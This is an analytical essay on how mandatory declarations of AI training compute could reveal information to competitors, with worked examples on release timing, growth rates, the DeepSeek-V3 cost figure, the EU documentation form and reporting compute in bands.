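OpenAI said in the GPT-4 system card that the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Meta said on 18 April 2024 that its largest Llama 3 model was still training, and it released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July. In early January 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3, which came out about six weeks later. For GPT-4.5, there is only a press report. The Verge wrote in October 2024 that OpenAI researchers had celebrated in September when they finished training a model code-named Orion, which OpenAI later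 released as GPT-4.5.

| Model | Training ended | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | After 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | Less than 14 weeks |
| GPT-4.5 | September 2024, according to the press | 27 February 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| Grok 3 | Early January 2025 (pre-training only) | 17 February 2025 | About 6 weeks |

These dates don't all mark the same event. Musk's announcement concerned pre-training, so the six weeks include any training that came afterwards. For Llama 3.1 405B, only an upper limit is known. Four models are too few to give a reliable average. Denain and Wu assume that research spending comes one quarter before the release it pays for. That figure falls within the range in the table, but they chose it to match company accounts to models and didn't measure it.

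Suppose the run in the example starts on 1 January. At 40 per cent utilisation, it ends around 13 February, and a lag of one quarter puts the release in mid-May. If utilisation could be from 30 to 50 per cent and the lag from six weeks to seven months, the release could come any time from mid-March to late September. Most of this uncertainty comes from the lag, which can shift the release by more than five months, while utilisation can shift the end of training by only 23 days.

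If the rival knows only that the developer has between 100,000 and 400,000 chips, the window runs from the start of March to late November. A vague start date widens it further. If an American notice from 15 April gave the start only as some time in the next six months, the run could start at any time until 15 October. Even if the rival knew the chip count, the release could then come at any time from July to the following July.

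A window that long is not much use for choosing a launch date, though it could still help a rival decide whether to hurry. Even a well-informed forecast can be wrong. The Verge, for example, reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December 2024. OpenAI denied planning to release it that year, and the model came out as GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025. The journalists apparently knew when training had ended, which a compute declaration would not show, and still expected the release at least two months too early.

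### What a series of declarations adds

With several declarations from the same developer, a rival can calculate how fast its training compute is growing. If the totals are C₁ and C₂ and the second comes t years after the first, compute grows each year by a factor of

(C₂/C₁)^(1/t)

Suppose a developer declares 5×10^25 FLOP in January 2025 and 3×10^26 in July 2026. Compute has grown sixfold in a year and a half, or about 3.3 times a year. That is somewhat slower than the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler gave for leading models in 2024. If that rate continues, a run in January 2028 would use about 1.8×10^27 FLOP.

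If each total could be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction, the annual growth could be anything from 2.2 to 5 times. But a developer that calculates both totals in the same way will probably make similar errors in both, which largely cancel when the rival divides one by the other. A series of totals can therefore give a fairly accurate growth rate even if the individual figures are inaccurate. If the developer changed its method between declarations, for example by starting to count synthetic data, the change would look like real growth.

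A rival can also use the same figures to estimate how many chips the developer used. Developers have good reason to keep a run to a few months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may overtake one still going. If the rival assumes the run lasted 50 to 150 days, the total of 3×10^26 FLOP implies between 58,000 and 174,000 chips of the kind in the example.

If run length and utilisation stayed the same, the sixfold increase means the cluster became six times as powerful. With new chips 2.5 times as fast as the old ones, this would take 2.4 times as many chips. But if the second run also lasted twice as long, the number of chips rose by only a fifth. To tell which happened, a rival needs information from outside the declarations, such as a cluster report or news of a large chip order.

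A gap in the series is harder to interpret. The developer might have skipped a generation to save its chips for a larger run, or it might be improving a model it has already declared. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's development. A developer could therefore release several improved versions over a year or more without another first notification, and a rival who saw only the notifications would see no sign of them.

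Under the American proposal, a company that had reported a large run would have had to confirm each quarter that it had no further large runs to report, including planned ones, and could have stopped only after seven confirmations in a row. From a confirmation on 15 April, a rival could have learned that the company did not expect to start a run above 10^26 operations before 15 October. If training took at least five weeks and preparation six, as in the example, a model from a new run of that size would have been unlikely before January. This could be more useful to a rival than a forecast launch date, because it would know when it did not need to hurry. But the company could still launch a model trained earlier or with less compute, and it could change its plans by the next notice.

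### What the series leaves out

Declared runs are only a small part of the computing a developer does. Before the final run, it trains smaller models to test ideas, generates data and sometimes trains large models that it never releases. Denain and Wu, who published their analysis with Epoch AI, compared what three companies spent on this computing. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate that about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024 went on the final runs of released models. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

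For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the compute of each released model, converted it into chip-hours and multiplied the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They ran this calculation 50,000 times with different values for price, utilisation and uncertain compute totals.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
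| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent, which is probably too low because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the research behind those models from the total.

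The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10 per cent of spending would account for about 18 per cent of the FLOP. A declaration covering only final runs would still omit about four-fifths of a developer's research computing.

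A rival could try to estimate the missing part. The run in the example takes about 208 million chip-hours, which would cost $310 million to $625 million at the same rental prices. If this was the developer's only final run of the year and accounted for 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of its research compute, the total research budget was $1.4 billion to $6.5 billion. The rival could learn little from such a wide range about whether the developer is investing more in research than its competitors.

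The hidden spending pays for finding out what works. Denain and Wu suggest that a company some way behind the leaders can learn from their results, skip many of the experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. If the idea is right, a follower could use a declared total to estimate the cost of training a competing model once the methods are known, but not to learn the methods or how much the leader spent on finding them.

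### When the forecast fails

A rival who assumes that each flagship model uses more training compute than the last can overestimate the next total. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5, released that August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. OpenAI had found that reasoning training after the main run gave large improvements for relatively little compute. According to Epoch AI, applying it to a smaller model was also quicker than scaling it up on a larger one, at a time when competitors were releasing models every few months.

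OpenAI has not published either total, so this is an estimate. If it is right, the lower total would not show that GPT-5 was a minor model or that OpenAI was running short of chips, though a rival with both declarations might have concluded either. When final runs account for only about a tenth of research compute spending, a developer can make them smaller while spending more on research overall.

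The forecast can also fail if a developer pauses training, for instance to fix a safety problem. A pause doesn't change the total compute the run takes, so a rival could not detect it from that figure. In the example, a two-week pause would extend the run from 43 to 57 days, almost exactly as long as an uninterrupted run would take at 30 per cent utilisation. Even a rival who learned the start and end dates could mistake a safety pause for inefficient use of the chips.

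A developer can also cancel a launch after training ends, for example if the model does badly in safety tests. A rival who had estimated the release date by adding a typical lag to the end of training would be preparing for a release that never came. The lags in the earlier table come only from models that developers released, so they make a launch look more certain than it is.

The earliest possible release date is more dependable, because delays and cancellations can't bring a launch forward. On 200,000 chips at 50 per cent utilisation, the run in the example needs at least 35 days, so a competitor that knew the start date and the hardware could count on at least that long to prepare. The developer could shorten the run only by adding chips, using them more efficiently or doing less training than it had declared.

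## How much a rival learns that it did not already know

A rival usually has some idea of a competitor's training compute before it sees a declaration. It may have heard rumours about chips, or compared the competitor's test scores with those of models whose compute is public. The harm from a leak depends on how much the exact figure adds to what the rival already knew.

### Measuring the leak in bits

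One way to measure a leak is by how far it narrows the range of values that the rival considers plausible. Since estimates of compute are usually wrong by a factor, the range is best measured on a logarithmic scale:

width = log (highest value / lowest value)

leak in bits = log₂ (width before / width after)

Each leaked bit halves the width of the rival's range on a logarithmic scale. For example, a range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP spans a factor of 100, and one leaked bit would reduce that to a factor of 10. If the rival considers all values in the range equally likely on this scale, the formula agrees with the standard measure of information.

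Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it released in 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, a factor of about 3 either way from the middle of the range. If Anthropic had declared 2.3×10^25 FLOP, a rival would know that the training compute, C, was between 2.25 and 2.35×10^25, allowing for rounding. On a log scale, that range is about 51 times narrower than Epoch AI's, so the declaration would leak 5.7 bits.

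The rival learns much less about the model's size. Assuming 40 to 550 training tokens per active parameter (r), as in the earlier example, it would have expected 58 to 645 billion active parameters (N) before the declaration and 83 to 310 billion after it. The new range is a little over half as wide on the log scale, so the rival learns only 0.9 bits about N. It doesn't learn more because uncertainty about N comes from both C and r, and the declaration narrows only C. The rival learns the same amount about the number of training tokens, D.

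Even 0.9 bits is probably too high, because the ends of the range for N require C and r to be at opposite extremes at once. If the errors in C and r are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, their combined width is the square root of the sum of their squared widths, and the leak about N is about 0.4 bits.

A declaration also reveals less about C if it is inaccurate. The European Commission's guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. A rival who allows for the full margin learns 1.8 bits about the compute the developer actually used, instead of 5.7.

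The table shows that a declared total reveals more when outsiders know less beforehand. The first row uses the average error of estimates based on test scores, and the others use the three grades of confidence in Epoch AI's guide to its database. All rows assume a declared figure that begins with 2.3, and the last column assumes it is exact apart from rounding.

| Outsiders already know C to within a factor of | Bits about C, exact declaration | Bits about C, declaration up to 30% off | Bits about N |
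|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 31 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A rival with good information about r gains more than the last column suggests. If it already knew the exact number of training tokens, all 5.7 bits it learned about C would be information about N. The declared total is therefore most useful to a rival that already knows a lot about the model but doesn't know both N and D, since a rival that knew both could have calculated the total itself.

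### What outsiders know without a declaration

The most systematic public estimates come from Epoch AI, which searched recent releases, test leaderboards and popular open models for any that passed 10^25 FLOP. It found 33 and could not confidently rule out another 22. It gave nine of the 33 estimates its highest grade for precision, 14 its middle grade and 10 its lowest. Eight of the models have no figure, only a judgement that they probably passed the threshold. The list cites a total announced by the developer for only one model, Inflection-2.

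When developers publish too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the model's undisclosed compute and takes the median. It fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Newer models need less compute to reach the same score, so including less efficient ones would make the estimates for newer models too high.

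To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10^24. It did better on Llama 3.1 405B, giving 2.6×10^25 instead of 3.8×10^25. These tests could only use models whose developers disclose their compute, so the error could be larger for developers that don't.

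The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so it has no estimates for closed models released in 2026. Extending it would be difficult because reasoning models' test scores also depend on the compute they use while answering, so Epoch AI does not use those scores to estimate their training compute. Analysts such as Alan Thompson publish rough estimates of parameters and tokens, but a compute estimate made by multiplying the two would be rougher than either.

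Outsiders had more information in 2023 than they do now. SemiAnalysis published what it presented as GPT-4's parameter count, token count and training infrastructure. Epoch AI used second-hand reports of the chips and running time to estimate 2.1×10^25 FLOP. It describes this estimate as speculative in its guide but gives it the middle grade in its list of large models. If no estimate for a closed model from 2026 is better than a factor of 31 either way, a declaration would give the public twice as many bits about N as in the Claude example. A declaration is therefore probably more informative now than it was in 2023.

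Rival developers are likely to have better information than the public. They know how much compute their own models took to train, and they hire each other's staff. When Inflection released Inflection-2.5, it said the model had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which implies that it had its own figure for a total OpenAI had never published. The bits in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a well-connected competitor would learn. They are more realistic for a model that nobody outside the developer has heard of, because a rival may not know whether to expect 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

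### How sensitive a bare total is

Baker and colleagues call declarations of compute use highly sensitive because they contain model weights and algorithms. They consider declarations of compute ownership, which describe data centres, less useful to competitors. An enemy could use the data centres' locations to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

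A compute total on its own belongs to neither group. It describes the use of chips, but a rival can't run it, copy it or train on it. It seems closer to a declaration of ownership in what it reveals. A rival who knows that a developer has 200,000 chips of the kind in the earlier timing example can already calculate that a 150-day run at 40 per cent utilisation would use about 10^27 FLOP. The total adds how much of that capacity the developer chose to use. If the developer files it before training, it also reveals a plan, which a list of data centres would not.

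Heim and Koessler are less worried about compute reporting. They argue that an outside party can verify compute without access to the model's architecture or training data, whereas testing a model's capabilities may require sensitive details. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how cloud companies could verify compute. These companies already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their chips, which would probably let them distinguish a large training run from other work and measure its compute. They would currently need direct access to a customer's code and data to find out what data it had trained on.

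This is a good argument that checking a total need not expose the model. But it doesn't show that the total itself is harmless, since a verifier who never sees any code could still pass the total to a competitor.

The role of cloud companies also weakens the case for secrecy. Anthropic has partnerships with Amazon and Google, both of which develop competing models. Their cloud businesses may already hold records that would let them calculate the compute of some of Anthropic's training runs. If those records reached the teams that build Amazon's and Google's own models, the teams would learn very little from a declaration. If internal barriers keep the records from those teams, Anthropic is already relying on rivals to protect the same information that a regulator would receive.

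### What developers choose to disclose

Developers' behaviour suggests that they consider compute worth hiding. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Because OpenAI withheld all of these together, the decision doesn't show how much it worried about compute in particular. A company that wants to hide its model's size, for example, has to hide at least one of training compute and the amount of training data, because anyone who knows both can estimate the size from the formula C = 6ND.

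The record across the industry is similar. The 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues included nine questions about compute, on topics such as hardware, running time and energy. The average score on these questions was 26 per cent, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Nine of the 13 companies published some kind of roadmap for future models, features or products, but only two published the compute of their final training run. Companies therefore seem more willing to discuss their plans than the compute used to train their existing models. But a roadmap contains only what a company wants to announce, and it can be vague.

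Companies also have reasons unrelated to rivals for not disclosing their training compute. Collecting the figures takes work, and one company that declined to take part in the index said its team was too busy. A public total above 10^25 FLOP might also attract regulators' attention. IBM and Writer, the two companies that disclosed their compute, sell mainly to businesses and may face different pressures than the developers of the largest models do.

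Some developers have been fairly open about the rough scale of their training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Inflection put a compute figure in its launch announcement, perhaps because a large number made the model sound impressive. Developers would be unlikely to make such remarks if they saw even the order of magnitude as a serious secret. They mostly withhold the precise figure and the details that would help a competitor interpret it.

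### What a rival could do with the figure

A rival's simplest use for the total is to match a competitor's spending. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a run of 3×10^26 FLOP would cost about $210 million. The higher estimate in the earlier discussion of research spending was $625 million. A rival could use this range to decide whether it can afford a similar run. But the price of compute falls steadily. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. The total also leaves out the experiments behind the run, which usually cost more than the run.

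A rival that also knows the run's start date and number of chips can use the total to help choose its own launch date. The rival gains most if the total is larger than it expected, because a larger run takes longer on the same chips and the rival may have more time than it thought.

A declared total may be most useful to a rival for redirecting its research. A total that is surprisingly low for a model's test scores suggests that better methods exist, as with the efficiency comparisons in the MIT study. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success convinces others that a result is possible, so they work harder to reproduce it. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the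 first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

In these examples, the laboratories learned from the model itself what was possible. A declared total would have added only how much compute the training took, which could help a laboratory decide whether to attempt something similar.

The number of bits a rival learns is a poor guide to how useful the disclosure is. A rival that expected a competitor to have used between 2 and 3×10^25 FLOP, and learns that the total was 2.3×10^25, has a more precise number but probably won't change its plans. If the declared figure were 2×10^24, it might reconsider its whole research programme. On the standard measure of information, an outcome the rival thought had a 1 per cent chance carries 6.6 bits, and one it thought had a 99 per cent chance carries about 0.01. But this measures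 only how surprising the news is, and surprising news may not be useful.

### The DeepSeek figure of January 2025

The best-known training figure to surprise people came from DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in late December 2024, gave the total for full training as 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. Almost all of this was pre-training. Extending the model to longer passages took 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million.

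DeepSeek also published V3's parameters and tokens, so we can check how much a rival could have learned from the chip-hours alone. Assuming 16-bit peak speeds and 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the rival would have estimated that the 2.664 million hours of pre-training used between 2.8 and 4.7×10^24 FLOP. That would have been a good estimate, since the true figure is about 3.4×10^24. Using the same range for r as before, the rival would then have expected between 29 and 141 billion active parameters. The actual number, 37 billion, is near the low end of that range.

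The figure mattered much more as a sign of efficiency. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o on standard tests, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, about 11 times as much as V3. OpenAI did not publish its own total, so Epoch based its estimate on test scores. An error of average size would put the true ratio at about 5 or about 25.

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia and other companies that depend on AI spending fell sharply. According to Epoch AI, investors were alarmed that DeepSeek had come so close to OpenAI, at least on some tests, with a fraction of the training compute. They feared that developers would need fewer expensive chips than planned.

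The figure had been public for a month before the fall, which suggests that it was not the only cause. In the meantime DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that attracted far more attention. The low training cost gave people a reason to worry once they had seen what DeepSeek could do. A leaked total may likewise have little effect until the developer releases a strong model.

Much of the later argument was about what the $5.576 million left out. The technical report says the figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also omits V3's teacher model, R1, as Casper and colleagues objected. Because it is based on a rental price, it doesn't show the cost of buying and running a cluster. As a rough guide, DeepSeek's total research compute spending for the year would have been between $25 million and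 $58 million if V3 had been its only final run and had taken the same share of that spending as the final runs of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied.

DeepSeek's figure fairly described what it claimed to cover. People misread it by comparing the cost of one final run with other companies' entire budgets, or by treating it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI from nothing. Epoch AI also thinks many claims about how cheaply DeepSeek trained R1 are overstated. If investors could misread a figure published with its exclusions, they could easily misread a leaked declaration without its counting rules.

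The episode is hard to interpret as a test of commercial harm, though. DeepSeek chose to publish the figure and gained a great deal of attention, while shareholders of other companies took the losses. It also released the model's weights and described its methods in detail, so any change in competitors' research could have come from those instead. Baidu cited DeepSeek when it abandoned closed models with ERNIE 4.5, but DeepSeek's open release explains that decision better than the cost figure does. American cloud companies kept building data centres despite the low figure. By April 2026, Epoch AI was describing this construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

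### Whether a rival short of chips can act

A common reply to worries about leaks is that the rivals who most want the compute total can't do much with it. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a declaration shows that the leading model took ten times the compute a rival can afford, the rival can't simply do a training run of the same size.

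Epoch AI concludes that such a rival probably could not make up the difference by using its chips more efficiently. The rival is unlikely to invent better methods faster than the leaders, because experiments also need compute and the leaders can pay more for researchers. Copying the leaders' methods would help, but the leaders can also copy the rival's. Even if the rival knew every method on the day of a launch, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time.

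Training on the outputs of a leading model, often loosely called distillation, offers the most help. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly this way, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the gain from distillation in that case, because other improvements contributed. Overall, it guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but not close it. It says the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough like reasoning models could change that estimate.

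The reply is convincing about matching a competitor's run, but it does not cover how a rival might use the number to choose a strategy. A rival that learns it is behind by a factor of 3 might be able to catch up through distillation and better methods, while one behind by a factor of 20 might do better to build cheaper models for a different market. The public estimates for GPT-4o are consistent with both small and large gaps, so an exact total could be useful even to a company that has no hope of matching it.

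A chip shortage can also end. Epoch AI thinks export controls and limited domestic production make it unlikely that the gap between Chinese and American developers will narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is less certain about the longer term. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and their government could invest more in production. A series of declared totals would help the government estimate how many chips its companies need when deciding whether to invest more.

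The reply also doesn't apply to competition among the leading American developers. A company with a similar number of chips could respond to a declaration by enlarging a planned run or launching a model earlier. Such a rival is also the most likely to have a good estimate of the total already.

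## Reporting in bands

A developer would reveal less by reporting training compute as a band, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, than as a more exact figure, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP. A regulator would still know roughly how large the training run was. The European Union already uses bands for some readers of a form on which developers document their models.

### The EU's documentation form

The form is an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary code whose signatories commit to documenting every general-purpose model they place on the European market. The form is separate from the notification a developer must send when it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP. The developer keeps the completed form and hands over individual items when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for them.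 National authorities must request items through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Recipients must keep the information confidential.

The *Model Documentation Form* asks for some figures twice, at different levels of precision. The AI Office can obtain the training compute, the total number of parameters and the number of training tokens to at least two significant figures. National authorities get the compute only to its order of magnitude, the tokens to at least one significant figure, and the parameters and training time in ranges. Of these figures, companies that build the model into their own products get only the parameter range.

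DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because its true figures are public. DeepSeek might not have to complete the form, since the code exempts many open-source models below the 10^25 threshold. The table shows what each kind of authority would see. The last two rows are estimates, explained below.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.4×10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
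| Total parameters | 6.7×10^11 | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.5×10^13 | 1×10^13 |
| Training time | 6×10^1 days; 1×10^5 H800-days | 1 to 3 months |
| Energy used for training | 3.8×10^3 MWh | 3.8×10^3 MWh |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 7.4×10^15 FLOP | 7.4×10^15 FLOP |

The form has no field for active parameters, but the AI Office could calculate them. Dividing the training compute of 3.4×10^24 operations by six times the 1.5×10^13 training tokens gives 38 billion, within 3 per cent of the true 37 billion. Dividing the chip-days by the calendar days gives about 1,700 chips, not far from the 2,048 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. An intruder who obtained the AI Office's copy would therefore learn nearly everything that earlier sections tried to infer.

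The coarse compute and token figures hide much more. If 10^24 means anything from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and 1×10^13 means 9.5 to 15 trillion tokens, the model could have between 11 and 175 billion active parameters. A reader could still infer that DeepSeek-V3 must be a mixture of experts with at most 35 per cent of its parameters active, because a dense model with at least 500 billion parameters would have needed at least 2.9×10^25 FLOP for that many tokens, well above the reported band.

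The parameter range is also revealing, because a rival that obtained it as a customer would know the model's total size better than outsiders who had tested it. For DeepSeek-V3, the range is 500 billion to 1 trillion, a factor of 2, whereas Li's estimates from factual questions could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction.

### Two exact figures among the coarse ones

National authorities can also request the energy used for training and the compute used for inference (answering users). Developers report both to at least two significant figures, and either figure would undo most of the protection that reporting in bands provides.

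The inference figure is the worse of the two. The developer chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports how many operations it takes. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so for DeepSeek-V3 the answer is 2 × 37 billion × 100,000, or 7.4×10^15 FLOP. A reader only has to divide by 200,000 to get back to 37 billion. Combining that with the rounded token count puts the training compute between 2.1 and 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a range of 1.6 times in place of the tenfold band. (The true total is just above this range because it includes some compute that the formula leaves out.)

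The form includes this field because the AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption. According to a footnote in the form, the energy used in answering depends on more than the model, so developers report only the number of operations, which depends on the model alone. This figure is fairer to developers, who can't control how efficiently other companies run their models, but it is also an almost direct measurement of the model's size.

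Rounding it to one significant figure would barely hide the model's size. A report of 7×10^15 FLOP would still imply between 32.5 and 37.5 billion active parameters, since the calculation involves no square root or unknown ratio. Rounding it down to its order of magnitude, as the form does for training compute, would widen the range to 5 to 50 billion.

The energy figure takes more work to use. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 3,800 megawatt-hours if each chip and its share of the building draw 1.38 kilowatts, as in the earlier H100 example. Someone who knew the type of chip could work backwards from the energy figure to estimate a total of 2.9 to 4.9×10^24 FLOP, assuming 30 to 50 per cent utilisation and 16-bit peak speed. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, so the estimate could be further off than that range suggests. National authorities may also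 request a description of how the developer measured its compute. If it lists the chips and hours, they can get the total directly from that.

Companies objected to some of this while the code was in draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for ranges instead of two-figure token counts and for the inference field to be removed. It said that both requirements went beyond the AI Act and put trade secrets at risk. The final form kept the inference field and made the token count less precise only for national authorities. The submission did not ask for bands on training compute, perhaps because the Act does cover compute used in development, as the submission acknowledged. Its complaint about inference seems justified, since the inference figure reveals more about a model's size than the training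 total does.

### A band on compute alone

Most rivals would never see a whole form, so it is worth asking how much a band protects when compute is the only figure in it. The formula for N gives the answer if each uncertainty is expressed as a standard deviation, a measure of spread, on a logarithmic scale:

spread of log₁₀ N = ½ × √((spread of log₁₀ C)² + (spread of log₁₀ r)²)

This assumes that C and r, the tokens-per-parameter ratio, vary independently. A spread of 0.4 in log₁₀ r is about right for the six models from 2026 compared earlier, and means that r is usually within a factor of 2.5 of its typical value. If the developer declares C exactly, the spread of log₁₀ N is half of 0.4, or 0.20.

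A tenfold band is one unit wide on the log₁₀ scale. If every value inside it is equally likely, its standard deviation is 1/√12, or 0.29, which raises the spread of log₁₀ N to about 0.25. The rival's estimate of the model's size is then usually within a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for an exact total. A hundredfold band would raise the spread only to 0.35.

By the earlier measure, reporting a band of 10^25 to 10^26 instead of 2.3×10^25 withholds 5.7 bits of information about compute but only 0.3 bits about the number of active parameters. The band conceals little more about the model's size because the unknown ratio already concealed most of it.

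A band protects a model's size mainly against rivals who have a good figure for its training tokens. Someone who knew that a developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens could calculate the number of parameters, N, from an exact compute total, while a band of 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would only place N between 11 and 111 billion.

A band hides a developer's growth rate much better. In the earlier example, totals of 5×10^25 and 3×10^26 FLOP a year and a half apart showed growth of 3.3 times a year. In tenfold bands, the developer would report 10^25 to 10^26 and then 10^26 to 10^27. The second total could be barely larger than the first or almost a hundred times larger, so annual growth could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 22 times a year.

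Bands also make efficiency harder to compare. By the MIT regression, a developer whose model scores 70 per cent is about 3.6 times as efficient as one whose model scores 60 per cent with the same total compute. If a rival knows only that both totals lie in the same tenfold band, either developer could be the more efficient one. DeepSeek-V3 would also have drawn less attention if totals had been reported in bands. Its total falls between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o falls in the band above, so readers would have known only that GPT-4o's total was between 1 and 100 times as large, rather than about 11 times.

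Outsiders sometimes learn nothing new from a band. Epoch AI had already estimated from public remarks that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, so declaring a band of 10^25 to 10^26 would have repeated public information.

### How a rival can narrow a band

The protection is weakest when a developer moves from one band to the next. Under the European Commission's guidelines, training after launch counts towards the same model, so a model's cumulative total can only rise. An update filed on the day the total passes 10^26 FLOP therefore reveals it more precisely than a declaration to two significant figures would. The documentation form has a space for the date of the last update, and signatories must keep old versions for ten years after a model's launch, so anyone who obtained the whole file could see roughly when the band changed.

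The precision of the information depends on how fast the developer trains and how soon it reports. If the developer had two weeks to file, as with the EU notification, the cluster of 200,000 chips in the timing example could add almost 10^26 FLOP before the update, so the total could be anything from 1 to 2×10^26 FLOP. Training at a tenth of that speed, which is more plausible for improvements to a finished model, would add only about 10 per cent.

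A treaty that required developers to update their band during training would be worse, because the dates of the updates would reveal roughly how many chips a run was using, which a single exact total declared afterwards would not. If a run passed 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and 10^26 on 31 March, its chips performed 9×10^25 FLOP in 30 days, or 3.5×10^19 per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, that takes about 87,000 chips of the kind used in the timing example.

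Reports on successive models also narrow the range. If each of a developer's flagship models takes about 2.2 times as much compute as the one before, the first to exceed 10^26 FLOP must have taken between 1 and 2.2×10^26, because its predecessor was below 10^26. The next must then have taken between 2.2 and about 5×10^26, so a rival can recover much of what the band was meant to hide by counting the models within it. This works only if compute grows steadily, which it doesn't always do. GPT-5, for example, probably took less than GPT-4.5.

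A rival can also combine bands from different regimes. If one government's bands have edges at 10^25 and 10^26 and another's have an edge at 3×10^25, a developer that reports to both may reveal that its total is between 10^25 and 3×10^25, a narrower range than either report gives alone. Governments that expect to share declarations, or to lose control of them, would do well to agree on the same edges.

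### The top band

The largest models are the hardest to hide in a band because so few developers can train them. Even if a regulator published only the number of models in each band, the industry could probably guess who had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's table of language models, which runs to July 2025 and mostly covers models with published weights, has only three above 10^25 FLOP, from Nvidia, Mistral and Meta. If those three were reported as an anonymous count, each company could exclude its own model and would have only two others to identify.

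Chip supply limits the total a developer can reach, so a top band with no upper limit doesn't necessarily protect more than an ordinary one. In 150 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 of the chips in the timing example can perform about 2.6×10^26 FLOP. If a rival knows that a developer has no more than 50,000 of these chips, "above 10^26" means between 10^26 and 2.6×10^26 FLOP for such a run.

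The problem recurs as training totals grow. If a developer's largest total grows fivefold a year, it passes through a tenfold band in about 17 months. At the fourfold rate that Heim and Koessler gave for leading models in 2024, this takes about 20 months. The first developer to enter each new band is alone there until a competitor catches up, and its total is still close to the lower edge. The band therefore reveals the most about the leader when rivals are most curious about it.

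Leaving the top band open for years would solve this by letting more developers fall into it, but the verifier would learn less and less from it. The EU form has an open top band for parameters, which covers anything above 1 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, are already both in it. For compute, the form avoids the problem by using orders of magnitude, which have no upper limit.

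### What the verifier loses

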